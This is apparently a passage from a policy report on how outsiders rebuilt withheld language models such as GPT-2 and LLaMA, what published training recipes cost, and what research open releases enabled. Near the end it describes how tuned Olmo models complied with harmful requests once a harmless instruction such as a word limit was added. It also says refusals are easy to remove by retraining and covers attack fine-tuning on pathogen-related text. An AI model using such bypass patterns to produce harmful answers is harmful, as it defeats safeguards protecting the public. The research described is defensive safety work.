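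These differences seem to have mattered little. Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, though they made the measurements themselves, and perplexity does not show how convincing readers find a model's articles. But Solaiman and colleagues, who worked with the original, also describe the rebuilt model as similar.

Researchers at Ai2 and the University of Washington had built Grover, a GPT-2-style model that writes fake news and helps detect it. The Brown students adapted Grover's training code to GPT-2's objective and kept its settings almost unchanged, since Grover had trained on a similar amount of text.

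The Brown students probably succeeded where Leahy did not mainly because they reused settings that already worked on a model of the same type, while Leahy had to work out the missing settings himself. The two projects were alike in most other ways. Both were run by students new to language models, who used free Google chips and gathered their own text from Reddit links. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI. With only two projects, skill and luck could also explain part of the difference, and Leahy's choice of training text may have hurt him too.

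OpenGPT-2 is also an early example of case (b), because it relied on another developer's code. The Grover team shared OpenAI's concerns and was releasing its own models in stages, holding back the large versions. Its training code still helped two students produce a public equivalent of GPT-2. Restricting Grover's weights did not prevent this, because the students did not need them.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that if two beginners could rebuild the model, many others could too, so keeping their version private would protect little. They also argued for publishing it because large language models were the best tools for spotting text written by similar models. The Grover team's results support this second argument, as its largest model recognised the output of Grover models with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that release helps with detection, but pointed out that it also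 makes misuse possible and that detectors make mistakes.

The students' dataset, OpenWebText, outlasted their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported nearly 500,000 downloads a month. OpenAI had withheld its data partly to make GPT-2 hard to copy, which led to a public substitute that thousands of later projects could use.

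### How much time OpenAI gained

Someone would almost certainly have rebuilt GPT-2 even if the Brown students had not. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion weights. OpenAI did not say how close the replications came, and Leahy's experience is a reason for some caution about that count. But the true number may have been higher, because Solaiman and colleagues were largely unable to find out how other groups' replication efforts were going.

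None of those groups had released a full-size model by August. The developer Hugging Face had decided against it, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. For at least six months, the public lacked an equivalent to GPT-2 mainly because capable teams chose not to publish one. Restraint of this kind is fragile because a single team's release is enough to end the delay, as happened here.

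Those six to nine months gave OpenAI and its partners time to study the model. In that period a research centre in California showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. A survey at Cornell University found that readers gave news articles from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. The small difference was one reason OpenAI felt able to release the full model, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

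That result also limits what the case can show about dangerous models. If GPT-2 had been able to do serious harm, nine months would have been a short delay, and withholding most of the recipe would have gained OpenAI little more than that. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that "security through obscurity" stopped being workable once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version, because motivated people could replicate the rest.

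They also thought staged release mainly affected people with low or moderate skill and resources. The weights matter most to people with little skill, who can run a model they could never train. The Brown release therefore extended access well beyond the few groups able to rebuild the model.

### Meta's LLaMA and RedPajama

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 in several sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. It shared the weights only with approved researchers, under a licence that barred commercial use, and said it wanted to prevent misuse. The accompanying paper described a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens, whose sources included Wikipedia, Common Crawl, the code site GitHub, the research archive arXiv and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (Willison, 2023). Meta did not release the dataset.

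Somebody leaked LLaMA's weights online soon after its release. Anyone willing to ignore the licence could then run or modify the model without training anything. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a leak becomes more likely as a developer shares a model with more partners. OpenAI had shared the full GPT-2 with a handful of groups, while Meta invited applications from researchers everywhere.

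Within two months, a group led by the American company Together, with university laboratories in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, published RedPajama, its own version of LLaMA's training dataset. It had the same mix of sources and slightly more than 1.2 trillion tokens. According to Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023), which appeared a week after the dataset, the aim was to train the whole LLaMA family and release it under a permissive licence.

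*RedPajama* (2024) describes a model with 3 billion weights that did well for its size and one with 7 billion that lagged behind Meta's LLaMA of the same size. Part of the gap probably came from the team's use of a 16-bit number format with limited precision in training. The team may also have lacked details that Meta's paper left out. The 7-billion model shows that a rebuild can fall short even when it closely follows a published list of data sources. Other groups also trained on the RedPajama data, so this one model does not show how close a rebuild of LLaMA could get.

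The leak makes it hard to say how much the rebuild added. It added almost nothing for someone with bad intentions, because the leaked weights were better and free. RedPajama mattered to people who wanted to obey the law, such as companies that could not build products on LLaMA because of its non-commercial licence. Willison saw the number of projects using LLaMA despite its licence as a sign of strong demand for an openly licensed alternative. That demand would probably have produced something similar even if Meta had not described its data in detail, but the description saved the RedPajama team from choosing its own data mix.

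The project then moved beyond LLaMA with a second dataset, taken entirely from the web, that brought the total to more than 100 trillion tokens. The team left this text unfiltered and added quality ratings so that other developers could do their own filtering. As with GPT-2, withholding one model led outsiders to publish a large part of a recipe that others could use.

### The attempts compared

| | Leahy's GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | RedPajama |
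|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld model | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | LLaMA, up to 65 billion weights |
| What the developer withheld | Weights, data, training code | Weights, data, training code | Data, training code; weights restricted, then leaked |
| What the rebuilders had | OpenAI's paper and small models | The same, plus Grover's training code and settings | Meta's paper and its list of data sources |
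| Who rebuilt it | One undergraduate | Two master's students, with colleagues at Brown | A company and several university laboratories |
| Time after the announcement | About four months | Six to nine months | Two months for the data, longer for the models |
| Cost | €600–800, plus free chips | About $50,000 of donated compute | No firm estimate |
| How close it came | Far worse | Similar on most tests | Behind LLaMA at 7 billion weights |
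| Would it have happened anyway? | Yes, others were doing the same | Almost certainly | Probably, because of the licence |

Of the three rebuilds, only OpenGPT-2 came close to the model it copied, GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced at least six months earlier. By then Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. RedPajama was further behind the strongest withheld model, because OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, a month after LLaMA. None of the three matched the strongest withheld model of its time, and the much newer Olmo 3 has not either.

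The delay also seems to grow with the size of the model. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, and outsiders took about two years to publish a model of its size, by which time other leading laboratories had trained better ones. A single sponsor could afford to rebuild GPT-2, and the price has fallen a long way since. By June 2024, Willison reported, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20. But rebuilding an old model, however cheaply, matters to a commitment to withhold weights only if the old model is still dangerous.

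Neither OpenAI nor Meta had published a fully open recipe for the model it withheld, so neither case can show that such a recipe is decisive. OpenGPT-2 comes closest, because its makers had complete training code and settings for a similar model, which probably made the difference between a good rebuild and a poor one. They collected the data themselves without OpenAI's cleaning rules, which suggests that working code and settings were harder to replace than the exact text. The case also gives some support to the argument about open recipes, at a scale where the compute cost about as much as a new car.

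A developer that withheld a strong model but published its complete recipe would provide a much better test. Few such cases exist, because developers that withhold weights on safety grounds usually also keep the data and training code private, as OpenAI did in 2019.

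## What does it cost to run a published recipe?

An outsider with a complete recipe still has to pay for the chips, and Ai2 has given one of the fuller public accounts of that cost. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days from the start of training to the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips set aside for the project. That makes about 1.38 million GPU-hours (56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips), or about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

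### What the $2.75 million leaves out

The $2.75 million figure covers the whole cluster for the whole period, whether or not every chip was busy. For the first nine and a half days, pretraining ran on only half of the chips. Ai2 also spent part of the time comparing candidate models, which an outsider who already knows the chosen settings could skip. The figure may therefore slightly overstate the price of a rerun.

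That cost does not include the 21 further days of reinforcement learning that turned Olmo 3 Think into Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training used 224 GPUs and added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000. An outsider would pay about $3 million in all to train the better model.

The figure also leaves out the experiments that came before the run, though some of them can be roughly priced. Ai2's code trains the 7B model at 7,700 tokens per second on each chip. The 80 or so tests of mathematical data for midtraining used about 800 billion tokens, which at that speed is 29,000 GPU-hours, or $58,000. Pretraining the 7B model would take about 213,000 GPU-hours, or $430,000. Ai2 also ran many other experiments and had learned a lot from two earlier generations of Olmo, so the true total is certainly higher. But the experiments that can be priced cost little compared with the final run, because Ai2 did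 them on small models.

Staff probably cost more than chips. Olmo 3 was Ai2's biggest project to date, with more than 60 authors and many support staff, according to Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who works on Olmo at Ai2. If, for illustration, 60 people each cost $250,000 a year and spent half a year on it, staff would cost $7.5 million, almost three times the price of the chips. A team rerunning the recipe needs fewer people, but still needs engineers who can keep 1,000 chips working for two months.

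### From Olmo 3 to larger models

To estimate the price of a larger model, it helps to know how much arithmetic a chip gets through in an hour. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token: two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For Olmo 3 32B, the calculation goes like this:

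1. Pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 chips (9.5 × 24 × 512 = 116,736 GPU-hours) and then 35 days on 1,024 chips (35 × 24 × 1,024 = 860,160 GPU-hours). The total is about 977,000 GPU-hours, or just under $2 million.
2. The model has 32 billion weights and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion = 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. Dividing the FLOP by the GPU-hours gives about 1.08 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour.

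This rate, about 30% of an H100's theoretical maximum, already includes the time Ai2 lost to crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble. Had its code run at its normal speed without interruption, pretraining would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth less. A second team should expect similar trouble.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without its weights. At Ai2's rate of 1.08 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, that much compute would take 18.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $37 million. Ai2's cluster of 1,024 chips would need about two years.

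The largest known training run is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. xAI released the model in 2025. At Ai2's rate, the run would take 463 million GPU-hours and cost about $930 million. Even with 100,000 chips, it would last more than six months.

### How far off these prices could be

Epoch AI's own estimate of the cost of Grok 4 is about half as high, at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. The two estimates use nearly the same price per hour. They differ because Epoch's figures imply that xAI got almost twice as much arithmetic out of each chip-hour as Ai2 did. xAI may well have run its chips more efficiently, but Epoch worked from the company's often vague public statements, so part of the difference may be error.

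*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that a GPU-hour costs between $1.50 and $3.00 and that pretraining achieves between 15% and 35% of a chip's maximum speed. A run of GPT-4's size then costs about $24 million at the lowest price and highest efficiency, and about $112 million at the highest price and lowest efficiency. A newcomer is more likely to pay close to the higher figure, though good published training code could help it spend less.

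Chips newer than the H100 do more arithmetic per hour but usually rent for more, so the price of the whole run changes less than the number of hours. The calculation assumes that nearly all the work is pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and Denain and Wu assume a much lower speed for it. A recipe with a very large reinforcement learning stage would therefore cost more per FLOP than Olmo's.

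For withheld models, even the amount of compute is a guess. Epoch marks its GPT-4 figure as low-precision. When a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch sometimes infers the compute from the model's test scores, and it found that such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch assumed that the training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At Ai2's rate, that comes to between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.5 to 7 times the listed figure.

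There are no good estimates for the withheld models of 2026, since Epoch's list ends in mid-2025. Epoch finds the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for a year after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost about $4.6 billion at Ai2's rate. Costs have grown more slowly than compute because chips have improved. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year, and a year of that growth after Grok 4 would bring the cost to between $1.2 billion and $2.2 billion.

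### What other developers paid

A few other developers have disclosed enough to check Ai2's rate. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This design is called a mixture of experts, and the rule of thumb applies to the 37 billion. Trinity Large, a 2026 model from the American start-up Arcee AI, has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion per token. The table compares the GPU-hours expected at Ai2's rate with what each developer reported.

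| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours at Ai2's rate | GPU-hours reported | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining only | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 million | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 million | about 6 million | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35 million | 31 million | $62 million |
| Trinity Large, pretraining only | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million | 1.6 million | $3.2 million |

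The predictions are within about 15% for the first three models, even though Llama 3.1 took 36 times as much compute as Olmo 3 32B. This makes the $37 million figure for a run of GPT-4's size fairly believable, since Llama 3.1 was a larger run. Trinity Large took about a third more GPU-hours than predicted, and used newer B300 chips, which rent for more. The extra hours may be because models that use a small fraction of their weights at a time are harder to run at full speed.

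*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million, including the later training stages. It states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some commentators doubted the figure. But the reported hours are about what a model of that size and design should need, and DeepSeek got almost exactly as much arithmetic per GPU-hour as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Anyone who thinks DeepSeek hid compute in the final run would also have to argue that it misstated the amount of training text.

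DeepSeek-V3 also suggests that a rebuilder would not need anything like GPT-4's compute to match its abilities. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek-V3 performed as well as Llama 3.1 405B or better with about an eleventh of the GPU-hours. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, or about $4.2 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train a national model.

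The Apertus figure is too low. *Apertus* (2025) warns that the 6 million GPU-hours leave out downtime, failures and early performance problems. It estimates that a well-prepared team would need about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 8.8 million GPU-hours, or nearly $18 million.

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, is harder to price because it trained its fully open models on Google's own chips, called TPUs. For its 8B model it used Google's TPU Research Cloud, a programme for researchers. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) presents the larger model as evidence that a small team can train a serious model with open software and data. The 32B team used whatever hardware it could get. According to Marin's retrospective, it changed the amount of text in each training step when it had three groups of one type of TPU, and again when it moved to an older type.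 The run also had many more sudden jumps in training error than the 8B run, and outsiders who followed it disagreed about whether the jumps were fatal. A team that can't afford a fixed block of chips has to spend engineering time on problems like these.

Unusually, Arcee has published a total that covers more than chips. According to Interconnects, it spent $20 million over six months on four models, and that figure includes compute, salaries, data, storage and operations. Pretraining Trinity Large took 33 days on 2,048 B300 chips. Even at $4 an hour per chip, twice the price used above, that run would cost $6.5 million, about a third of the total.

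### Experiments against the final run

The final run is also a small part of what a commercial laboratory spends on chips for research and development. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch, compared the two for three companies. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the spending from documents the firms filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and estimated the cost of each company's final runs. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch estimate based on press reports of its finances.

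| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs | Saving if every experiment could be skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million | 90% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million | 88% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million | 77% |

If a developer spent in these proportions and its final run cost $37 million, it would have paid between about $160 million and $390 million for compute in total. An outsider with the full recipe might pay only the $37 million. Denain and Wu similarly conclude that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost.

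Those savings are an upper limit, and a rebuilder would probably save much less. OpenAI's $5 billion also paid for basic research, models it never released and experiments that will only help later models. Someone rebuilding one model wouldn't need to repeat that work even without a published recipe. A rebuilder also has to redo some of the search for settings if it changes the model's size or its chips. The $5 billion is also a rough estimate. OpenAI's reported figures included $1 billion for research compute, spread over several years. Epoch assumed the period was two years, doubled the $1 billion to estimate spending in 2024, and added $3 billion for training.

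The larger problem is the comparison with starting from nothing, because an outsider without the recipe could still use Olmo's recipe, DeepSeek's reports and whatever else developers have published. That is one reason Cottier put the value of knowing GPT-3's settings at only 8% of GPT-3's compute, far below the shares in the table. A newly published recipe saves only the experiments that older publications have not already made unnecessary.

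Arcee did much of its catching up this way. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told Lambert that the company spent about two months choosing a design, mostly by looking for published methods that another laboratory had used or a reputable team had tested well. It chose a newer training algorithm, Muon, partly because Moonshot had just used it for its Kimi model. Lambert replied that Ai2 would have wanted serious evidence of its own before taking that risk. Arcee also left out two other techniques because it was already trying so many new things. It still ran some expensive trial runs, including Trinity Mini, a model with 26 billion weights that it trained largely to reduce the risk of the big run. Training Trinity Mini took about 45 days on 512 chips, or about $1.1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

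If published methods spare companies some experiments, those that follow the leaders should devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and MiniMax's higher share depends on one uncertain estimate for a video model, Hailuo 02. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's.

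*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runs that produced its new models used about 2 million GPU-hours, out of 9 million allocated to the publicly funded project. That is 22%, close to MiniMax's share, although some of the allocation may have gone to things other than experiments.

A recipe also saves more when the model is less standard. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) adds up all the compute behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The final run took a much larger share of the compute for Moshi's language model than for its other parts, because the language model was the most standard component. Runs of less than one GPU-day made up 42% of all runs but used almost none of the compute, while runs of more than five GPU-years used 43% of the pretraining compute. A recipe therefore saves the most when it shows outsiders which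 large, unusual experiments they can skip.

So the laboratories' 77–90% is probably a poor guide to the value of Olmo's recipe. Olmo 3 is a fairly standard model that Ai2 developed through small experiments, and its recipe mainly saves an outsider staff time and the price of finished data. A laboratory's ratio would apply better to a withheld model that depended on an expensive discovery, if its developer published how it was made.

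### Starting from someone else's weights

A full rerun is often unnecessary, because an outsider can start from a model that someone has already released. Xu and colleagues did this with their own earlier models. They had trained Apertus 70B on 15 trillion tokens, and they continued pretraining it on 2 trillion more. At Ai2's rate, the extra pretraining comes to about 780,000 GPU-hours, or $1.6 million.

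Adapting a model to a narrower purpose is cheaper still. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama for South-East Asian languages. Its developers continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, and the listed work took about 76,000 GPU-hours, or around $150,000. MiniMax did the reinforcement learning for its M1 model on 512 chips in three weeks, for $530,000.

These prices matter for case (b), in which an outsider tries to match a withheld model with another developer's recipe. If a strong enough base model is available, the published post-training recipe is the cheapest part for an outsider to rerun. But no amount of cheap post-training is known to make a small base model match a much larger withheld one, so an outsider who wants the larger model's abilities may still have to pay for pretraining.

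### How fast the price falls

The price of training a model of a given ability falls every year, as chips improve and developers find better data, designs and settings. How long a price barrier lasts depends on how fast the price falls. Training has to become 18.5 times cheaper for the $37 million run to cost $2 million, which is about the price of pretraining Olmo 3 32B. If the price falls to a third of its previous level every year, this takes log 18.5 ÷ log 3, or about 2.7 years. The table includes the same calculation for the $930 million run.

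| Fall in price per year | $37 million run falls to $2 million | $930 million run falls to $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 6 times | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 16 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The evidence for the slower rates is better, and the longest record is for GPT-2. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a model trained with nanochat, a small open training program, beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training that cost about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Klaba claimed that training costs had fallen twentyfold in three years, which is 2.7-fold a year. DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the compute of GPT-4, which came 21 months earlier. That is a fall of just under threefold a year, before counting any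 improvement in chips. DeepSeek-V3 is probably the better model, and GPT-4's compute is uncertain, so the true rate could be quite a bit higher.

The evidence for rates of 6 or 16 times a year is much weaker. DeepSeek-V3 needed about an eleventh of Llama 3.1's GPU-hours, and the two models appeared within months of each other, but they came from different developers, and some of DeepSeek's methods may already have been available to Meta. Gains measured on small models may not carry over to large ones, and the price of passing a particular set of tests may fall faster than the price of everything else a model can do. It seems reasonable to plan for about three times a year and treat the faster rates as possible but unproven.

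Open recipes contribute to this fall in cost. When DeepSeek published its design and Moonshot showed that Muon worked at scale, other developers could train more cheaply without doing the experiments themselves. A developer that publishes the recipe for a withheld model gives outsiders the same gains immediately, so they only have to pay for the final run.

Cheaper training lets more people train an old model, but it also lets the richest developers train a better one, as Pilz, Heim and Brown have pointed out. Those developers can also buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI used all of its 2025 capacity at once, it could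 perform GPT-4's training computation in about 11 hours at Ai2's rate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

An outsider who rebuilds a withheld model for $2 million three years later will usually have a model far behind the best of the day. That lag is reassuring if the worry is competition, or an attacker with better AI than the defenders have. It is much less reassuring about a specific dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because that ability remains just as dangerous as the leading models improve, unless the newer models make defence easier.

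### Who can pay

The table uses the costs above and adds the number of chips that would finish each run in 90 days. The GPT-2 price is for a single machine with eight chips.

| Scale of the run | Cost of the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $73 | 8 chips for 3 hours | Almost anyone |
| Olmo 3 32B | $2–3 million | about 640 | Well-funded research groups, start-ups, most large companies |
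| Apertus 70B | $12–18 million | about 4,100 | Start-ups with investors, national research centres |
| GPT-4 | $24–112 million | about 8,600 | The best-funded start-ups, large technology companies, most governments |
| Grok 4 | $490–930 million | 114,000–214,000 | The largest technology companies and AI laboratories, a few governments |

Few organisations would find a training run at the scale of Olmo 3 too expensive. Commitments to withhold weights are meant to keep models from small groups that want to do harm, and some of those groups could raise $3 million. They would also need engineers and a cloud provider willing to rent them hundreds of chips for months. Those are probably bigger obstacles than the price, and a published recipe removes only part of the need for engineers.

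Arcee is roughly the smallest private company that could train a model at the next level up. It has about 30 staff, had raised $50 million in total, and spent much of its remaining cash on Trinity Large, according to Mint. Many venture capital funds turned it down, some because they had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic and feared that Arcee would hurt those investments. Switzerland's public universities trained Apertus on Alps, a national supercomputer. Other governments with a supercomputer that size could rerun the recipe without a special budget if they gave it priority over other research.

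Companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute in a year, could afford a run of GPT-4's size, though it would take a large share of that budget. Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to release open-weight models, has raised more than $2 billion and could pay for dozens of such runs. There are also enough chips. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and 8,600 chips are about half a percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

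Having enough money for a run of Grok 4's size does not guarantee access to the chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that "Money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Epoch's five leading developers each had the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s at the end of 2025, enough to repeat Grok 4's run in about a month at Ai2's rate. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a buyer with a billion dollars might be able to lease a cluster that large if the owner agreed.

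## What is gained by publishing the whole recipe?

Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about $2 million of computing, and few university groups can spend that much to answer one question about how a model learns. When a developer publishes its data, code and checkpoints, those groups can study the run without paying for it. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) lists Ai2's aims as transparency, reproducibility and accessibility. The value of those aims depends on what outsiders have done with the releases.

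### What models memorize, and when

Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, which is a problem when the text contains, say, a patient's details. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether a trial run using little compute could tell a developer which passages a large model would memorize. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They picked Pythia because it was the only suite trained on public text that used the same data for every model size and had enough checkpoints.

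Pythia's small models were poor predictors of what its largest model memorized. The 12-billion-weight model memorized about 96% of what the 70-million-weight model did, but that overlap made up only 20% of the larger model's total. Even the 6.9-billion-weight model memorized only 80% of that total, and a checkpoint of the 12-billion-weight model from about a sixth of the way through training had memorized half. So a developer who sees that a small model has not memorized a sensitive passage can't conclude that the large one won't.

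Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used the same models to study how memorization develops. They compared memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training text, rarer memorized passages, and similar passages that the model had not memorized. In the 1B model, the error on the often-repeated passages had diverged from the error on the other passages by step 256 of 143,000, and the error on the rare ones had done so by step 1,000. They also found a likely reason why the model saw most memorized text many times. Training on other material keeps working against memorization of the repeated passages, so the model has to see them again, but it mostly doesn't interfere with the rare passages the model memorizes. They could remove the memorized passages from the final model by changing a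 small set of weights, mostly in the lower layers.

With only the finished weights, Eichin and colleagues could have found that a model repeats a passage, but not how often it had been trained on the passage or when it learned it. Even in the Pythia release, EleutherAI did not publish the optimizer states, the running averages that training software uses to scale each update, so Eichin and colleagues had to estimate part of them and leave out the rest.

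They also retested passages that Biderman and colleagues had listed as memorized, and 10–20% failed. They attribute the failures to small numerical differences between the two set-ups, and now doubt that an exact match over 32 tokens is a robust definition of memorization. They could make this check because Biderman and colleagues had published the list and EleutherAI had published the models.

### Where an ability comes from

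Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an attempt to find out which kinds of text taught Olmo 3 to reason about people's beliefs, feelings and intentions. The team sampled about 5.68 million documents, less than half a percent of the training text, from 576 categories of topic and format. It then estimated how strongly each document influenced the model's answers on each of four tests.

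The model's answers on the social reasoning test drew unusually heavily on literature, customer support exchanges and question-and-answer threads. Its answers on the other three tests, including one of social-science knowledge, drew more on technical and scientific writing. When the team made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its social reasoning score fell further than when the model unlearned random documents from the same category.

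Someone with only the weights could have measured the ability but not traced it to training documents, because the method requires knowing that the model was trained on them. The findings may not generalize well, though. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call the unlearning test "partial causal validation". They repeated the work on two other models with public training data and found that removing influential text again hurt the matching ability, but the text that mattered differed with each collection of training data. Knowing which documents matter in Olmo 3 is therefore little help in working out which matter in a withheld model.

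A simpler tool, OLMoTrace, finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data, and shows the user the matching documents. According to Ai2, it works for any model whose training data the user can get. It helps users check facts, although a match doesn't prove that the model relied on that document.

### Faults that outsiders found in Olmo

The most direct safety benefit so far comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). They compared OLMo 2 7B immediately before and after preference tuning. They identified how tuning had shifted the model's answers to real users' prompts and which pairs of answers in the tuning data pushed in the same direction, then grouped the shifts and pairs together. One group revealed a problem they had not been looking for. The tuned model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added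 a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.63% of its answers were harmful, while the untuned model almost never complied. Ordinary safety tests tend to miss this because they use the harmful request by itself.

The cause was in the data, which Ai2 had built by collecting answers from 20 models and having GPT-4o grade them. For some harmful requests, GPT-4o had rated the answer that complied higher. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 pairs (of 378,341) most closely linked to the behaviour and ran the tuning again, which cut the harmful rate to 2.86%. Removing 30,000 random pairs cut it only to 6.67%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the suspect pairs cut it to 1.66%, but made the model somewhat worse at arithmetic. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, not counting the retraining.

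An outsider with only the final weights might have found the behaviour by chance, but could not have found its cause or tested a fix, because both steps required the preference data and the checkpoint from before tuning. Xiao and Aranguri name this requirement as the main limit on their study, since among recent competitive models only the Olmo family is released with both the data and the checkpoint.

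Olmo 3 had a similar fault. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that preference tuning on Ai2's public dataset made the model easier to trick into harmful answers. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of the damage to preference pairs that again rewarded compliance. Goodfire's method also flagged changes that nobody would have written a test for, such as the model being more willing to write fan fiction in which characters fart in a pond and kill the fish.

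Aranguri worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, and Ai2 has an interest in publicising work that depends on its releases. But in this case Ai2 publicised a safety flaw in its own model, found by people it doesn't employ. Other developers' private preference data may well contain similar mistakes, but outsiders can't check it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Refusals are easy to train out of a model once someone has its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, a project of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to retrain for harmful use if dangerous material is left out of its pretraining data.

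The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and Pythia's architecture, on 550 billion tokens apiece, mostly from a public web dataset called DCLM. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list typical of research on dangerous pathogens. A small classifier could then be used to identify harmless documents among those flagged and restore them. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much compute as the training. By the arithmetic in the last section, each model would take about 21,000 GPU-hours, or $42,000, so a non-profit could afford to train several for one experiment.

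O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public test of biology facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they first had to repair the test. In the version that doesn't let a model compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text broke those other safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

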